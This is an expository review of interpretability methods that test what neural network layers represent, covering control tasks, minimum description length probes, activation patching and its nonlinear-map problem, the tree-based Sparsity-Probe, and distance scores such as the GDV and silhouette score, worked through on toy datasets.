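*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective method by the control task, but the researchers' other tests had shown the opposite. They attribute the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random tags. The assumption is false because the tags depend on the word, which the representation does contain.

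Selectivity depends heavily on what counts as a "word", as the four clusters show. Suppose each cluster is one word and gets a random label, which allows 16 labellings. A quadratic probe can fit all of them because its separate coefficients for the offset, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ let it assign any four values to four points. Its control accuracy is 100%, so its selectivity on the XOR labels is zero. A linear probe fits 14 of the 16 labellings and gets half the points right on the other two, an average of 94%. Its selectivity on the XOR labels is 50 − 94, or −44 points.

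If each point is instead its own word, random labels tell a probe nothing about new points. Every probe then gets 50% on the control, and the quadratic probe has a selectivity of 50 points on both the clusters and the rings, although the probe and the data haven't changed. Barez and colleagues describe control labels in this looser way, as random labels for inputs. Such a control can't detect memorisation if no test input also occurs in the training set.

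Pimentel and colleagues also used a control, but theirs replaces BERT's vectors with fastText's and keeps the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the vectors are equivalent as long as the control is random.

### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine that Alice has activation vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With two equally likely labels and no probe, each label takes one bit. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 0.014 bits for 0.99. Bob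 doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

In the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

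$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose we split 100 points from the four clusters into blocks that end at 10, 20, 50 and 100. A quadratic probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on 10 examples and 0.99 after 20. It then needs 10 bits for the first block, 1.5 for the second and 1.2 for the remaining 80 labels, or 12.7 in total. If a neural-network probe can only guess until it has trained on 50 examples, and then reaches 0.99, it needs 50.7 bits. Both probes end up with 100% accuracy, but the neural network needs four times as many bits. A logistic probe never gets past guessing, so it needs all 100 bits, both here and on the rings.

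The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe. Alice sends the probe's weights, each only as precisely as the task requires, and then the labels. Voita and Titov used a version that removes unnecessary units during training, so they could also report the size of the final probe.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

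| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. On the first contextual layer, the real tags took about 0.10 bits per word and the random tags 0.56. The variational code cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random tags. Across 10 probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors ranked the two tasks incorrectly in eight cases, while code length ranked them correctly in all 10.

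Researchers still use these probes. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes both codes. But the code length is stable only within a family of similar probes, such as the neural networks of different sizes and depths that Voita and Titov tested. The choice of family still matters, since the clusters' code length is 100 bits with a logistic probe and 12.7 bits with a quadratic one. The measure can show that a regularity is easy for a given kind of probe to learn, which is more informative than accuracy alone.

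### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A simpler check is to train the same probe on the raw inputs and on a network with random weights. If the inputs form the four clusters, a quadratic probe already separates the classes there, so 100% accuracy at a hidden layer is not evidence that the network made them separable. A linear probe gets 50% on those inputs and 100% after a layer that computes $(x_1+x_2)^2$, so that gain does come from the layer.

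Linear separability may not come from training, since a wide random layer can also produce it, as Xu, Yaras and colleagues proved. Linear probes, like nonlinear ones, therefore need the untrained network as a baseline.

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random matrices in all the layers above them. With a probe's help, encoding the part-of-speech tags in one collection of texts took 462 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 294 from the first layer of the random copy, and 192 from the first layer of the trained model. The random layer therefore achieved more than half of the trained layer's saving, presumably because random mixing already gives the probe some access to the neighbouring words. The probes' accuracies were close, at 95.7% for the random layer and 97.8% for the trained one.

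Hewitt and Liang found an even smaller gap. A linear part-of-speech probe got 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer, so accuracy gives little evidence that the layer had learned anything about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network, which means it depended less on recognising individual words when it was applied to ELMo. Hewitt and Liang infer that it must have relied on something ELMo had learned.

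### A linear probe that may have read the format

Choosing a linear probe doesn't settle whether the network deserves the credit either. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* trained probes on Qwen3-14B that separated three kinds of reasoning, with a perfect score on held-out questions at layer 32 of 40. The study took 250 questions from each of three public tests, one of logical deduction, one of school science (standing for induction) and one of finding the best explanation for two observations. It labelled each question by the test it came from.

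The activation vectors came from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. The three tests also differ in vocabulary, subject and number of answer options. To see whether such differences explained the result, the researchers predicted each activation vector from three features (which test the question came from, the number of options and the length of the model's answer) and subtracted the prediction. A new linear probe trained on what remained had an accuracy of about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

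Each kind of reasoning comes from its own test, so subtracting everything the test label predicts gives the three classes nearly equal means. A logistic probe then falls to chance, as it does on the rings, and would do so even if the layer represented the kind of reasoning perfectly. These data therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

The other evidence avoids that problem but is weaker. The researchers added the difference between two class means to the model's activations as it answered, to push it from one kind of reasoning towards another. This had about the same effect as adding random vectors of equal length. On one measure, the targeted vectors scored 40.0% and the random ones averaged 31.7%, with 5 of the 20 random directions doing at least as well as the targeted ones (p = 0.286). With only 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, so the test could easily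 have missed a moderate effect.

A standard control task wouldn't have caught the confound, because random labels for individual questions don't carry over to new questions and the probe would have looked highly selective. The control has to match the suspected shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

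### From what a probe can read to what the network uses

Control tasks, code lengths and baselines all concern what a probe can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. A successful probe, linear or not, is evidence only for the first condition.

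A probe is most convincing when it resembles the part of the network that uses the layer's output. At a language model's last hidden layer, a linear probe matches the network's final step, which is also linear. If that layer held the two rings, no token's score could be higher everywhere on the outer ring than anywhere on the inner one. Saurez and colleagues note that attention, which moves information between tokens, also passes activations through linear maps, so linear probes have a counterpart in the middle layers too.

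But the middle layers also feed nonlinear blocks, which can decode patterns such as "country" in BlueDot's classifier, so a linear probe is too weak to stand in for the layers that follow. A probe as strong as the rest of the network would be the fair match, but such a probe can solve the task by itself.

Probe accuracy also can't show when a network uses the information a probe decodes. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had a model evaluate nested true/false expressions step by step. Linear probes could still decode an intermediate result long after the model had computed it. Manifold capacity, a geometric measure of how easily a hyperplane can separate the classes, rose just before the model wrote the result, fell, and rose again when the model needed the result for a later step. Chun and colleagues distinguish information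 that a probe can retrieve from information that the model has prepared for use. The timing fits that distinction, but showing that the model uses the information requires changing the activations.

### Swapping activations

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces part of the base activations with the matching part from the source, and then completes the base run. If that part holds a variable the network uses, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

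Take a network whose hidden layer holds the four clusters and whose output depends on $(x_1+x_2)^2$, which is 4 for one class and 0 for the other. Rotate the coordinates by 45° to get

$$u=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The output is now $2u^2$. Suppose the base is (1,1), with $u=\sqrt2$, and the source is (1,−1), with $u=0$. Replacing only $u$ moves the hidden activations to (0,0), and the output falls from 4 to 0, the value for the source's class. For every pair of inputs, the network gives the source's class after $u$ is swapped, while swapping $v$ never changes the output. The network therefore uses the class distinction along the direction $u$, even though a logistic probe on this layer scores 50%.

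The rotation is linear, but the classes aren't linearly separable along $u$, because one lies at $\pm\sqrt2$ and the other at 0. An interchange intervention transfers the whole value of $u$ from one input to another, so it works however the class depends on $u$. "Linear" is therefore a weaker requirement here than for probes. A linear map only has to isolate the right directions, and the classes can be arranged in any way within them.

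With real networks, the researcher has to find the rotation. Distributed alignment search does this by gradient descent. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between pairs of inputs, and adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match those of the algorithm after the corresponding swap. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the outputs match.

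Geiger and colleagues describe a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs have the same relation, such as both containing identical objects. No group of individual neurons corresponded to "the first pair is identical", but rotating a hidden layer revealed a variable that did.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Causal interventions seemed to avoid the probe-capacity objection, because they test the network's own behaviour. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the objection returns as soon as the map may be nonlinear. They prove that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

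1. The possible inputs are countable, as all texts are.
2. Every layer gives each input its own activation vector.
3. At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The map can act as a lookup table. Because each activation vector belongs to one input, the map can recover the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm requires and store it in some of its coordinates. After the swap, the map has to turn the new combination of coordinates back into activations. It can output a vector for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires, in which case the map has carried out the algorithm's computation itself. The argument in Pimentel's 2020 paper on mutual information also relies on distinct inputs having distinct activations.

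The proof only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They repeated the experiment with two pairs of objects on a three-layer network. Rotations matched the hypothesised algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the variables were easier to find early on. With a nonlinear map, the match was almost perfect in every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached a match of over 80%.

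They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stop just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect scores from the start of training.

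Sutter and colleagues report that their maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. In the experiment with pairs, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that a map can be trained for every algorithm from limited data, or that the map will generalise. Sutter and colleagues call the map in the proof an extreme form of overfitting.

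Linear maps gave better evidence about the network. During training, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so they too may have learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map.

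Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is permitted, and their definition doesn't specify the right class. They compare this to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, with loose enough mappings, almost any physical object implements any computation. They respond by looking at generalisation and prediction, which is where the maps of Sutter and colleagues failed. A map that still works on names it wasn't trained on has picked up something in the network, or has at least learned a general rule instead of memorising examples.

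As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no demonstration that a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable nonlinearly. They count the circular features for days and months as linear. The lack of examples is only weak evidence against such representations, because most searches have allowed only linear maps, and a search with unrestricted maps would find one in almost any network.

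## What does the Sparsity-Probe measure?

The Sparsity-Probe measures how hard it is to describe the boundary between classes, which can have any shape. Ben-Shaul and Dekel proposed it in 2021 because linear probes had failed on their spiral, their circles, and their cloud with an inner and an outer class. It fits decision trees to the labels and measures how quickly the trees' corrections shrink. Like Voita and Titov's code length, it penalizes complexity, which it measures in rectangular boxes because a decision tree divides space into boxes.

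### From labels to wavelets

The method treats the labels as a function on the layer's space. With two classes, the function is 0 on one class and 1 on the other. With more classes, the function's value for each class is a different corner of an equilateral triangle, a regular tetrahedron or a similar shape in higher dimensions, so that the values for any two classes are equally far apart.

The simplest approximation of this function is its average over all the points. A decision tree improves on this by splitting the space in two at a threshold on one coordinate and using the average label on each side. It keeps splitting each region until the region contains a single class or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

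Every cut makes two corrections, one for each new region. Elisha and Dekel (2016), in *Wavelet decompositions of Random Forests*, call these corrections wavelets, after the functions that engineers use to describe a signal as a coarse outline plus finer and finer details. If the tree cuts a region $\Omega'$ out of a larger region $\Omega$, the size of the correction is

$$\|\psi_{\Omega'}\|=|E_{\Omega'}-E_{\Omega}|\,\sqrt{|\Omega'|}$$

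where $E$ is the mean label in a region and $|\Omega'|$ is the region's share of the whole.

Suppose points are spread evenly over a unit square, with one class in the left half and the other in the right. The mean label is ½, and a cut down the middle changes it by ½ on each side. Each half has size ½, so each of the two corrections is $\tfrac12\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.354$. Now suppose the square has four quadrants labeled like a checkerboard, which is the XOR pattern again. A cut down the middle leaves both halves with a mean of ½, so its corrections are zero. The next cuts separate the quadrants and make four corrections of $\tfrac12\sqrt{1/4}=0.25$.

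### From wavelets to the transition index

The $\tau$-sparsity combines the corrections of a tree into one number:

$$N_\tau=\Big(\sum\|\psi\|^\tau\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

At $\tau=1$ this is a plain sum, about 0.71 for the half-and-half labelling and 1.00 for the checkerboard. At $\tau=2$ both labellings score 0.5. So does every labelling with two equal classes that a tree separates completely, because the squares of the corrections always add up to the variance of the labels, which is ¼. Lowering $\tau$ makes the number of corrections count for more and their size for less. If a tree needs $K$ corrections of equal size, then

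$$N_\tau=\tfrac12\,K^{\,1/\tau-1/2}$$

with $K=2$ for the half-and-half labelling and $K=4$ for the checkerboard.

Now suppose that the tree can keep cutting forever. For some labellings the sum is then infinite when $\tau$ is small and finite when $\tau$ is large. The transition index $\tau^*$ is the value where it changes from one to the other, and a lower value means that the corrections die out faster. The alpha-score is the exponent in the formula above, taken at this point:

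$$\alpha=\frac1{\tau^*}-\frac12$$

Alpha also determines how fast the limit on a forest's error shrinks as the forest keeps more of its corrections. *Function space analysis of deep learning representation layers* (Elisha and Dekel, 2017), the predecessor of the Sparsity-Probe, proves that if a forest keeps only its $M$ largest corrections, the error is at most a constant times $M^{-\alpha}$. Halving this limit takes four times as many corrections when alpha is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many when alpha is 0.1.

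A square whose label changes across its diagonal shows why the transition occurs. Halving the square both ways gives two quadrants that contain a single class and two that are smaller copies of the original problem. Each round therefore has twice as many mixed squares as the last, with corrections half as large. At $\tau=1$, every round adds 0.85, so the sum diverges. Above 1, each round adds less than the one before and the sum is finite, so $\tau^*=1$. The same argument applies to any smooth curve, because the number of small squares that a curve passes through doubles each time their width halves.

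| Labelling | $\tau^*$ of an endless tree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Each class fills separate boxes | 0 | no upper limit |
| Classes meet along a smooth curve in the plane | 1 | 0.5 |
| Classes meet along a smooth surface in 10 dimensions | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| Random labels | 2 | 0 |

The half-and-half labelling and the diagonal one are both linearly separable, but the first has a $\tau^*$ of 0 and the second has the same $\tau^*$ as a circle or a spiral. They differ because the trees can only cut parallel to the axes. Elisha and Dekel note this restriction and say that cuts in arbitrary directions could give a higher alpha. Rotating the activations therefore changes the score, which breaks Lee and Kondor's rule that a probe's result shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

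### The standard examples

On the two rings, four cuts are enough. Cuts at 1 and −1 on both axes leave a square that contains the whole inner ring. It contains none of the outer ring, because the corners of the square are only 1.41 from the centre. The table gives the sum of the corrections at $\tau=1$, with each region's size measured as its share of the points:

| Labelling | Cuts | Sum at $\tau=1$ |
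|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 1 | 0.71 |
| Four clusters | 3 | 1.00 |
| Two rings | 4 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 points with random labels | hundreds | roughly 16 |

By this measure the rings are harder than the clusters, although a quadratic probe separates both without error. Both are still far from random.

Unlike any linear measure, the Sparsity-Probe also distinguishes the rings from the overlapping lines (one class from −1 to 1, the other from −3 to 3). On the lines, two cuts isolate the outer parts and add only 0.66 to the sum, but the middle is a random mixture of three parts of one class to one part of the other. A deep tree keeps cutting the middle until each piece contains only one class. If that takes 400 corrections of equal size, they add about 7 to the sum.

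### Two chosen thresholds

Real data always give a finite tree, whose sum is finite at every $\tau$, however small. Strictly, $\tau^*$ is therefore 0 for any dataset in which no point has two labels. The definition of nonlinear separability has the same weakness.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel get around it by estimating $\tau^*$ from how steeply $N_\tau$ rises as $\tau$ falls, using two thresholds that they chose themselves, 0.1 and 0.4. A simplified rule shows how much such a choice can matter. If $\tau^*$ is taken to be the point where the slope of the curve reaches −1, the half-and-half labelling gets 0.77 and the checkerboard 1.10. If the threshold is −2 instead, they get 0.61 and 0.90. The order stays the same, but the values drop by 0.16 and 0.20.

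The size of the forest also matters. Ben-Shaul and Dekel use three trees with a maximum depth of 15. In Elisha and Dekel's formula for a forest, three identical trees have the same sum as one tree at $\tau=1$ but three times the sum at $\tau=\tfrac12$, so adding trees makes the curve steeper even when they add no new information. A tree of depth 15 can also have up to 32,768 final regions, enough to give every point in a small dataset its own region.

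Values of $\tau^*$ can still be compared between layers as long as the thresholds, the forest and the number of points stay fixed, but a single value is hard to interpret without a baseline.

### Results on artificial data

On the three artificial datasets, Ben-Shaul and Dekel report a $\tau^*$ of 0.98 for the spiral, 0.93 for the circles and 0.99 for the nested clouds (which they call Gaussian quantiles). The alpha-scores are 0.52, 0.58 and 0.51.

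These numbers are hard to interpret because Ben-Shaul and Dekel give no score for linearly separable classes or for the same points with shuffled labels. In theory, every smooth boundary in the plane has a $\tau^*$ of 1, including a slanted straight line, and random labels have a $\tau^*$ of 2. All three scores are close to 1, as expected for a curved boundary, but a finite forest with chosen thresholds needn't follow the theory. If shuffled labels scored 1.6 under the same settings, the results would be good evidence that the probe detects structure that linear probes miss, but a score of 1.05 would make them nearly uninformative. Anyone using the method can run this check in minutes.

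The spiral gets a slightly better score than the nested clouds, even though one circle separates the clouds and the spiral needs a much more complicated curve. This is probably because the inner and outer clouds touch, while the arms of the spiral have empty space between them. A tree can stop cutting once its boxes fit inside that gap. The Sparsity-Probe's score therefore depends on both the width of the gap and the shape of the boundary, so it can rank datasets differently from a probe's degree, which depends only on the shape.

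### Results on trained networks

Ben-Shaul and Dekel mainly apply the method to image classifiers. They score each layer on the training images, compare networks of different depths and architectures, and look for layers that contribute little or perform badly. They say the method's main advantage is that it does this without a test set.

Elisha and Dekel had already found that alpha rises from layer to layer in trained networks. Their version keeps the largest corrections, up to 1,000 of them, plots the remaining error against the number kept on logarithmic axes, and takes alpha from the slope. Alpha rose with depth in a four-layer classifier of city sounds and in small networks for CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST handwritten digits. In the CIFAR-10 network, the pattern began to appear after 20 passes through the data and was stronger after 50.

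Ben-Shaul and Dekel also compared their score with clustering indices, which rate how compact and well separated the classes are. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 in good networks and −0.39 to −0.43 in bad ones. In a good network, then, the Sparsity-Probe gives nearly the same information as a measure that takes less computation. In the bad networks the two kinds of score tended to move in opposite directions, but a correlation can't show which of them is right. Testing that would require a layer where the classes are known to be nested or interleaved. A correlation of about −0.4 can also be due to chance. Across ten layers, for example, unrelated scores would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

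### Greedy cuts and the XOR pattern

The four clusters are a difficult case for the trees themselves. CART, the standard algorithm for building a decision tree, is greedy, so at each step it picks the cut that reduces the error most, without considering later cuts. On the XOR pattern, no single cut parallel to an axis reduces the error. The best tree starts with a cut through the middle, but a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing that cut because it brings no immediate improvement.

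With many points, the first cut depends entirely on noise and tends to fall near the edge of the data, as *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) explains. According to *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023), the next cut is perpendicular to the first and runs through the middle. Separating the classes then takes three levels of cuts instead of two. On the checkerboard, a first cut one quarter of the way across raises the sum at $\tau=1$ from 1.00 to 1.36, while a first cut that removes only 1% of the square raises it to 1.07. In two dimensions, the greedy algorithm therefore makes the pattern look slightly more complicated than it is.

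The problem gets much worse when most coordinates are irrelevant to the pattern. Suppose two of a layer's 2,048 coordinates form the four clusters and the rest are noise. The first cut will almost certainly use a noise coordinate, as in the example in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026), and so will most of the cuts after it. If each cut picks a coordinate at random, a path of 15 cuts has about a 1.5% chance of using either relevant one. The tree will then separate the training points by memorising noise, and the layer will score about as badly as one with random labels. A forest doesn't remove the problem, because *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves lower bounds on the error of both greedy trees and their ensembles on this pattern when few of many coordinates matter. An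 algorithm that looks two cuts ahead finds the pattern, but checking pairs of cuts across thousands of coordinates takes far more computation.

Rotating the four clusters by 45° puts them on the axes, at (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). One cut then isolates a whole cluster, so the greedy algorithm makes progress from the start, and the sum at $\tau=1$ is 0.96. Trained layers usually spread a feature over many coordinates, so the worst case may be rare in practice. But the score still depends heavily on the clusters' orientation, whereas a rank-1 product probe would classify them perfectly in both orientations.

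### Memorised labels

Because the Sparsity-Probe uses only training data, a layer could get a good score by memorising. Elisha and Dekel tested something close to this. They gave random labels to between 10% and 40% of the training images, trained a network on the result and measured alpha at the last hidden layer:

| Share of images with random labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
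| MNIST | 0.28 | 0.106 | 0.084 | 0.052 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.204 | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.003 |

The drop is large, because halving the error limit takes about 12 times as many corrections at an alpha of 0.28 and about ten billion times as many at 0.03. Elisha and Dekel conclude that their index can detect the amount of mislabelling from the training data alone.

However, they don't report whether the networks had fitted the wrong labels. This matters because a network that has memorised all its labels can map each class to a tight cluster in its last hidden layer, whatever the labels are. A few cuts separate ten such clusters, so alpha is as high for random labels as for correct ones. The low scores in the table suggest that the networks hadn't reached that stage.

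Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with ten hidden layers on partly random labels. They classified each training image by the nearest class mean in a given layer. In the last hidden layer this worked whether or not some labels were wrong, so a score computed there would probably not have revealed the wrong labels.

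The earlier layers did show a difference. On MNIST with correct labels, the nearest-mean rule first classified 99% of the training images correctly at the fifth layer. With 2% of the labels random, it first did so at the tenth. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the rule first reached 98% at the fifth layer with correct labels and at the sixth with 10% or 25% random labels. A researcher who wants to use the Sparsity-Probe to detect memorisation should therefore compute it at every layer and compare the profile with that of a network trained on clean labels. Scoring held-out images would be a more direct check, but the method was designed to avoid needing a test set.

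### Later work

Other researchers have mainly used the older version. In *Smooth Sailing*, Jukić and Šnajder (2022) applied Elisha and Dekel's alpha to BERT and ELECTRA, two language models with 12 layers each. They were studying active learning, where a model helps choose which examples people label next. Labels are scarce in this setting, so there is often no validation set to show when to stop training.

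They found that the profile of alpha across the layers changed with training. Alpha rose steadily towards the output after 5 passes through the data, peaked before the last few layers after 15, and was flat after 100 passes, which they used to overfit the models deliberately. The 5-pass models did worst, although Elisha and Dekel had taken a steady rise as a sign that a network performs well. A rise in alpha from layer to layer is therefore not a reliable sign of quality, at least when a pretrained model learns from a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

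Jukić and Šnajder turned this into a rule that continues training as long as the peak keeps moving towards earlier layers. They tested it on BERT, after extra pretraining on unlabelled text from the same task, with five text datasets and five ways of choosing examples. The rule raised the number of combinations in which active learning beat random selection by a statistically significant margin from 22 of 25 to all 25. It also improved the models that learned from randomly chosen examples. This is the best evidence so far that a tree-based smoothness score is useful in practice, although it covers only two models and one kind of task. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) also recommends this kind of smoothness analysis for comparing layers.

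Ben-Shaul and Dekel, who developed the Sparsity-Probe, replaced $\tau^*$ with a simpler measure in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022). They counted how often the nearest class mean in a layer disagrees with the network's final answer. This disagreement fell from layer to layer in both image and language models, and kept falling as training continued after the networks had fitted all their training data. They also added a term to the training loss that pulls the activations of intermediate layers towards their class means. On STL-10, a set of photographs with few labels, this raised test accuracy at the end of training from 54.1% to 56.7%. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the gain was less than 0.1 percentage points.

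Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that learn from images without labels, and again used linear probes and nearest class means. They cite the Sparsity-Probe only as earlier work. The change saves computing time, since a nearest-mean rule needs one average per class and the Sparsity-Probe needs a forest for every layer. But it also gives up the reason for the original method, because a nearest-mean rule fails on the two rings and the four clusters for the same reason as a logistic probe.

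## What do distance and neighbour scores measure?

A researcher can also score a layer directly from the distances between its activation vectors, without training a classifier or growing a forest. Ben-Shaul and Dekel compared the Sparsity-Probe with scores of this type. Some average over all pairs of points and reward compact classes, so the two rings score poorly, as they do with a linear probe. Others use only each point's nearest neighbours. On these, the rings get a perfect score if the points are dense enough, which is hard to achieve in many dimensions.

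### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, objected to using classification accuracy for hidden layers. To measure it, a researcher has to attach and train an extra output layer, so the result no longer describes the network alone. Their generalized discrimination value (GDV) has nothing to fit. It first rescales every coordinate $d$ by its mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ over all the points:

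$$s_{n,d}=\frac12\cdot\frac{x_{n,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

It then subtracts the average distance between classes from the average distance within them:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left[\frac1L\sum_{l}\bar d(C_l)-\frac{2}{L(L-1)}\sum_{l<m}\bar d(C_l,C_m)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions, $L$ the number of classes, $\bar d(C_l)$ the mean distance between two points of class $l$, and $\bar d(C_l,C_m)$ the mean distance between a point of class $l$ and a point of class $m$. The score is about 0 when the labels are shuffled, and −1 when two classes of equal size have each shrunk to a single point.

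Schilling and colleagues checked the formula on pairs of round Gaussian clusters centred at (0,0) and (1,1). With a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, the clusters were clearly apart and the GDV was −0.72. With a standard deviation of 1, they overlapped heavily and the GDV was −0.14. Adding a third dimension that copied the second did not change the GDV.

Schilling and colleagues also misstate the GDV of two Gaussian clusters that are two standard deviations apart. They write that it reaches −1, but their formula gives about −0.23. The clusters in their first check were seven standard deviations apart and scored only −0.72.

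The GDV was intended to be comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes, but its lowest possible value depends on that number. After the rescaling, the average squared distance between two random points is always $D/2$. If ten equal classes have each shrunk to a point, only nine in ten random pairs have a distance above zero, so the average squared distance between classes is $0.56D$. The GDV therefore cannot fall below −0.75 with ten equal classes.

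### Average distances on the standard examples

On the two rings, the average distance between two random points is 1.27 within the inner ring and 2.55 within the outer ring, so the average distance within classes is 1.91. The average distance between points on different rings is 2.13. Subtracting this from the within-class average gives −0.22, which the rescaling shrinks to a GDV of −0.07, close to the value for shuffled labels.

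The four clusters score slightly better, with a GDV of −0.21. Half of the pairs within a class come from the same cluster and are almost 0 apart, and the other half come from opposite clusters and are 2.83 apart, for an average of 1.41. Points of different classes are always 2 apart.

The silhouette score, an older measure from cluster analysis, has the same weakness. For each point, it takes the average distance to the other points in the point's own class and the average distance to the points in the nearest other class. It subtracts the first average from the second and divides by the larger of the two. A point scores nearly 1 if it is deep inside a compact, isolated class, and below 0 if it is closer on average to another class than to its own. The dataset's silhouette score is the average of its points' scores.

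Points on the inner ring have a silhouette score of 0.40. Points on the outer ring score −0.16, because they are closer on average to the inner ring than to their own ring, half of which lies on the far side. The overall average is 0.12, compared with 0.29 for the four clusters. In *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, Teng, Yan and colleagues (2025) list nested rings and interleaved crescents as classic cases where the score fails. They note that cutting each crescent into short arcs would raise the score, although the crescents are the real groups.

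Both scores even rate the overlapping lines (one class from −1 to 1, the other from −3 to 3) as better separated than the rings. The lines have a GDV of −0.09 and a silhouette of 0.15, although no boundary can separate them.

Another problem is that the GDV rescales every coordinate to the same spread, however little the coordinate matters. Adding 98 coordinates of pure noise to the two tight clusters that scored −0.72 changes the GDV to about −0.01, even if the noise was originally tiny. A hyperplane would still separate the clusters almost perfectly. The score also depends on the direction of the gap. Two clusters with a standard deviation of 0.2 and centres 2 apart score −0.80 if the gap runs diagonally and −0.42 if it runs along one axis.

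### Separation that falls during training or in early layers

Schilling and colleagues computed the GDV for every layer of fully connected networks with 15 hidden layers. On the MNIST digits, it fell quickly over five layers to about −0.4 and then levelled off. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it stayed flat or rose for about five layers, then fell to about −0.1. They call the rise an energy barrier and suggest that the network has to merge and recombine complex classes before it can separate them. Networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve on CIFAR-10.

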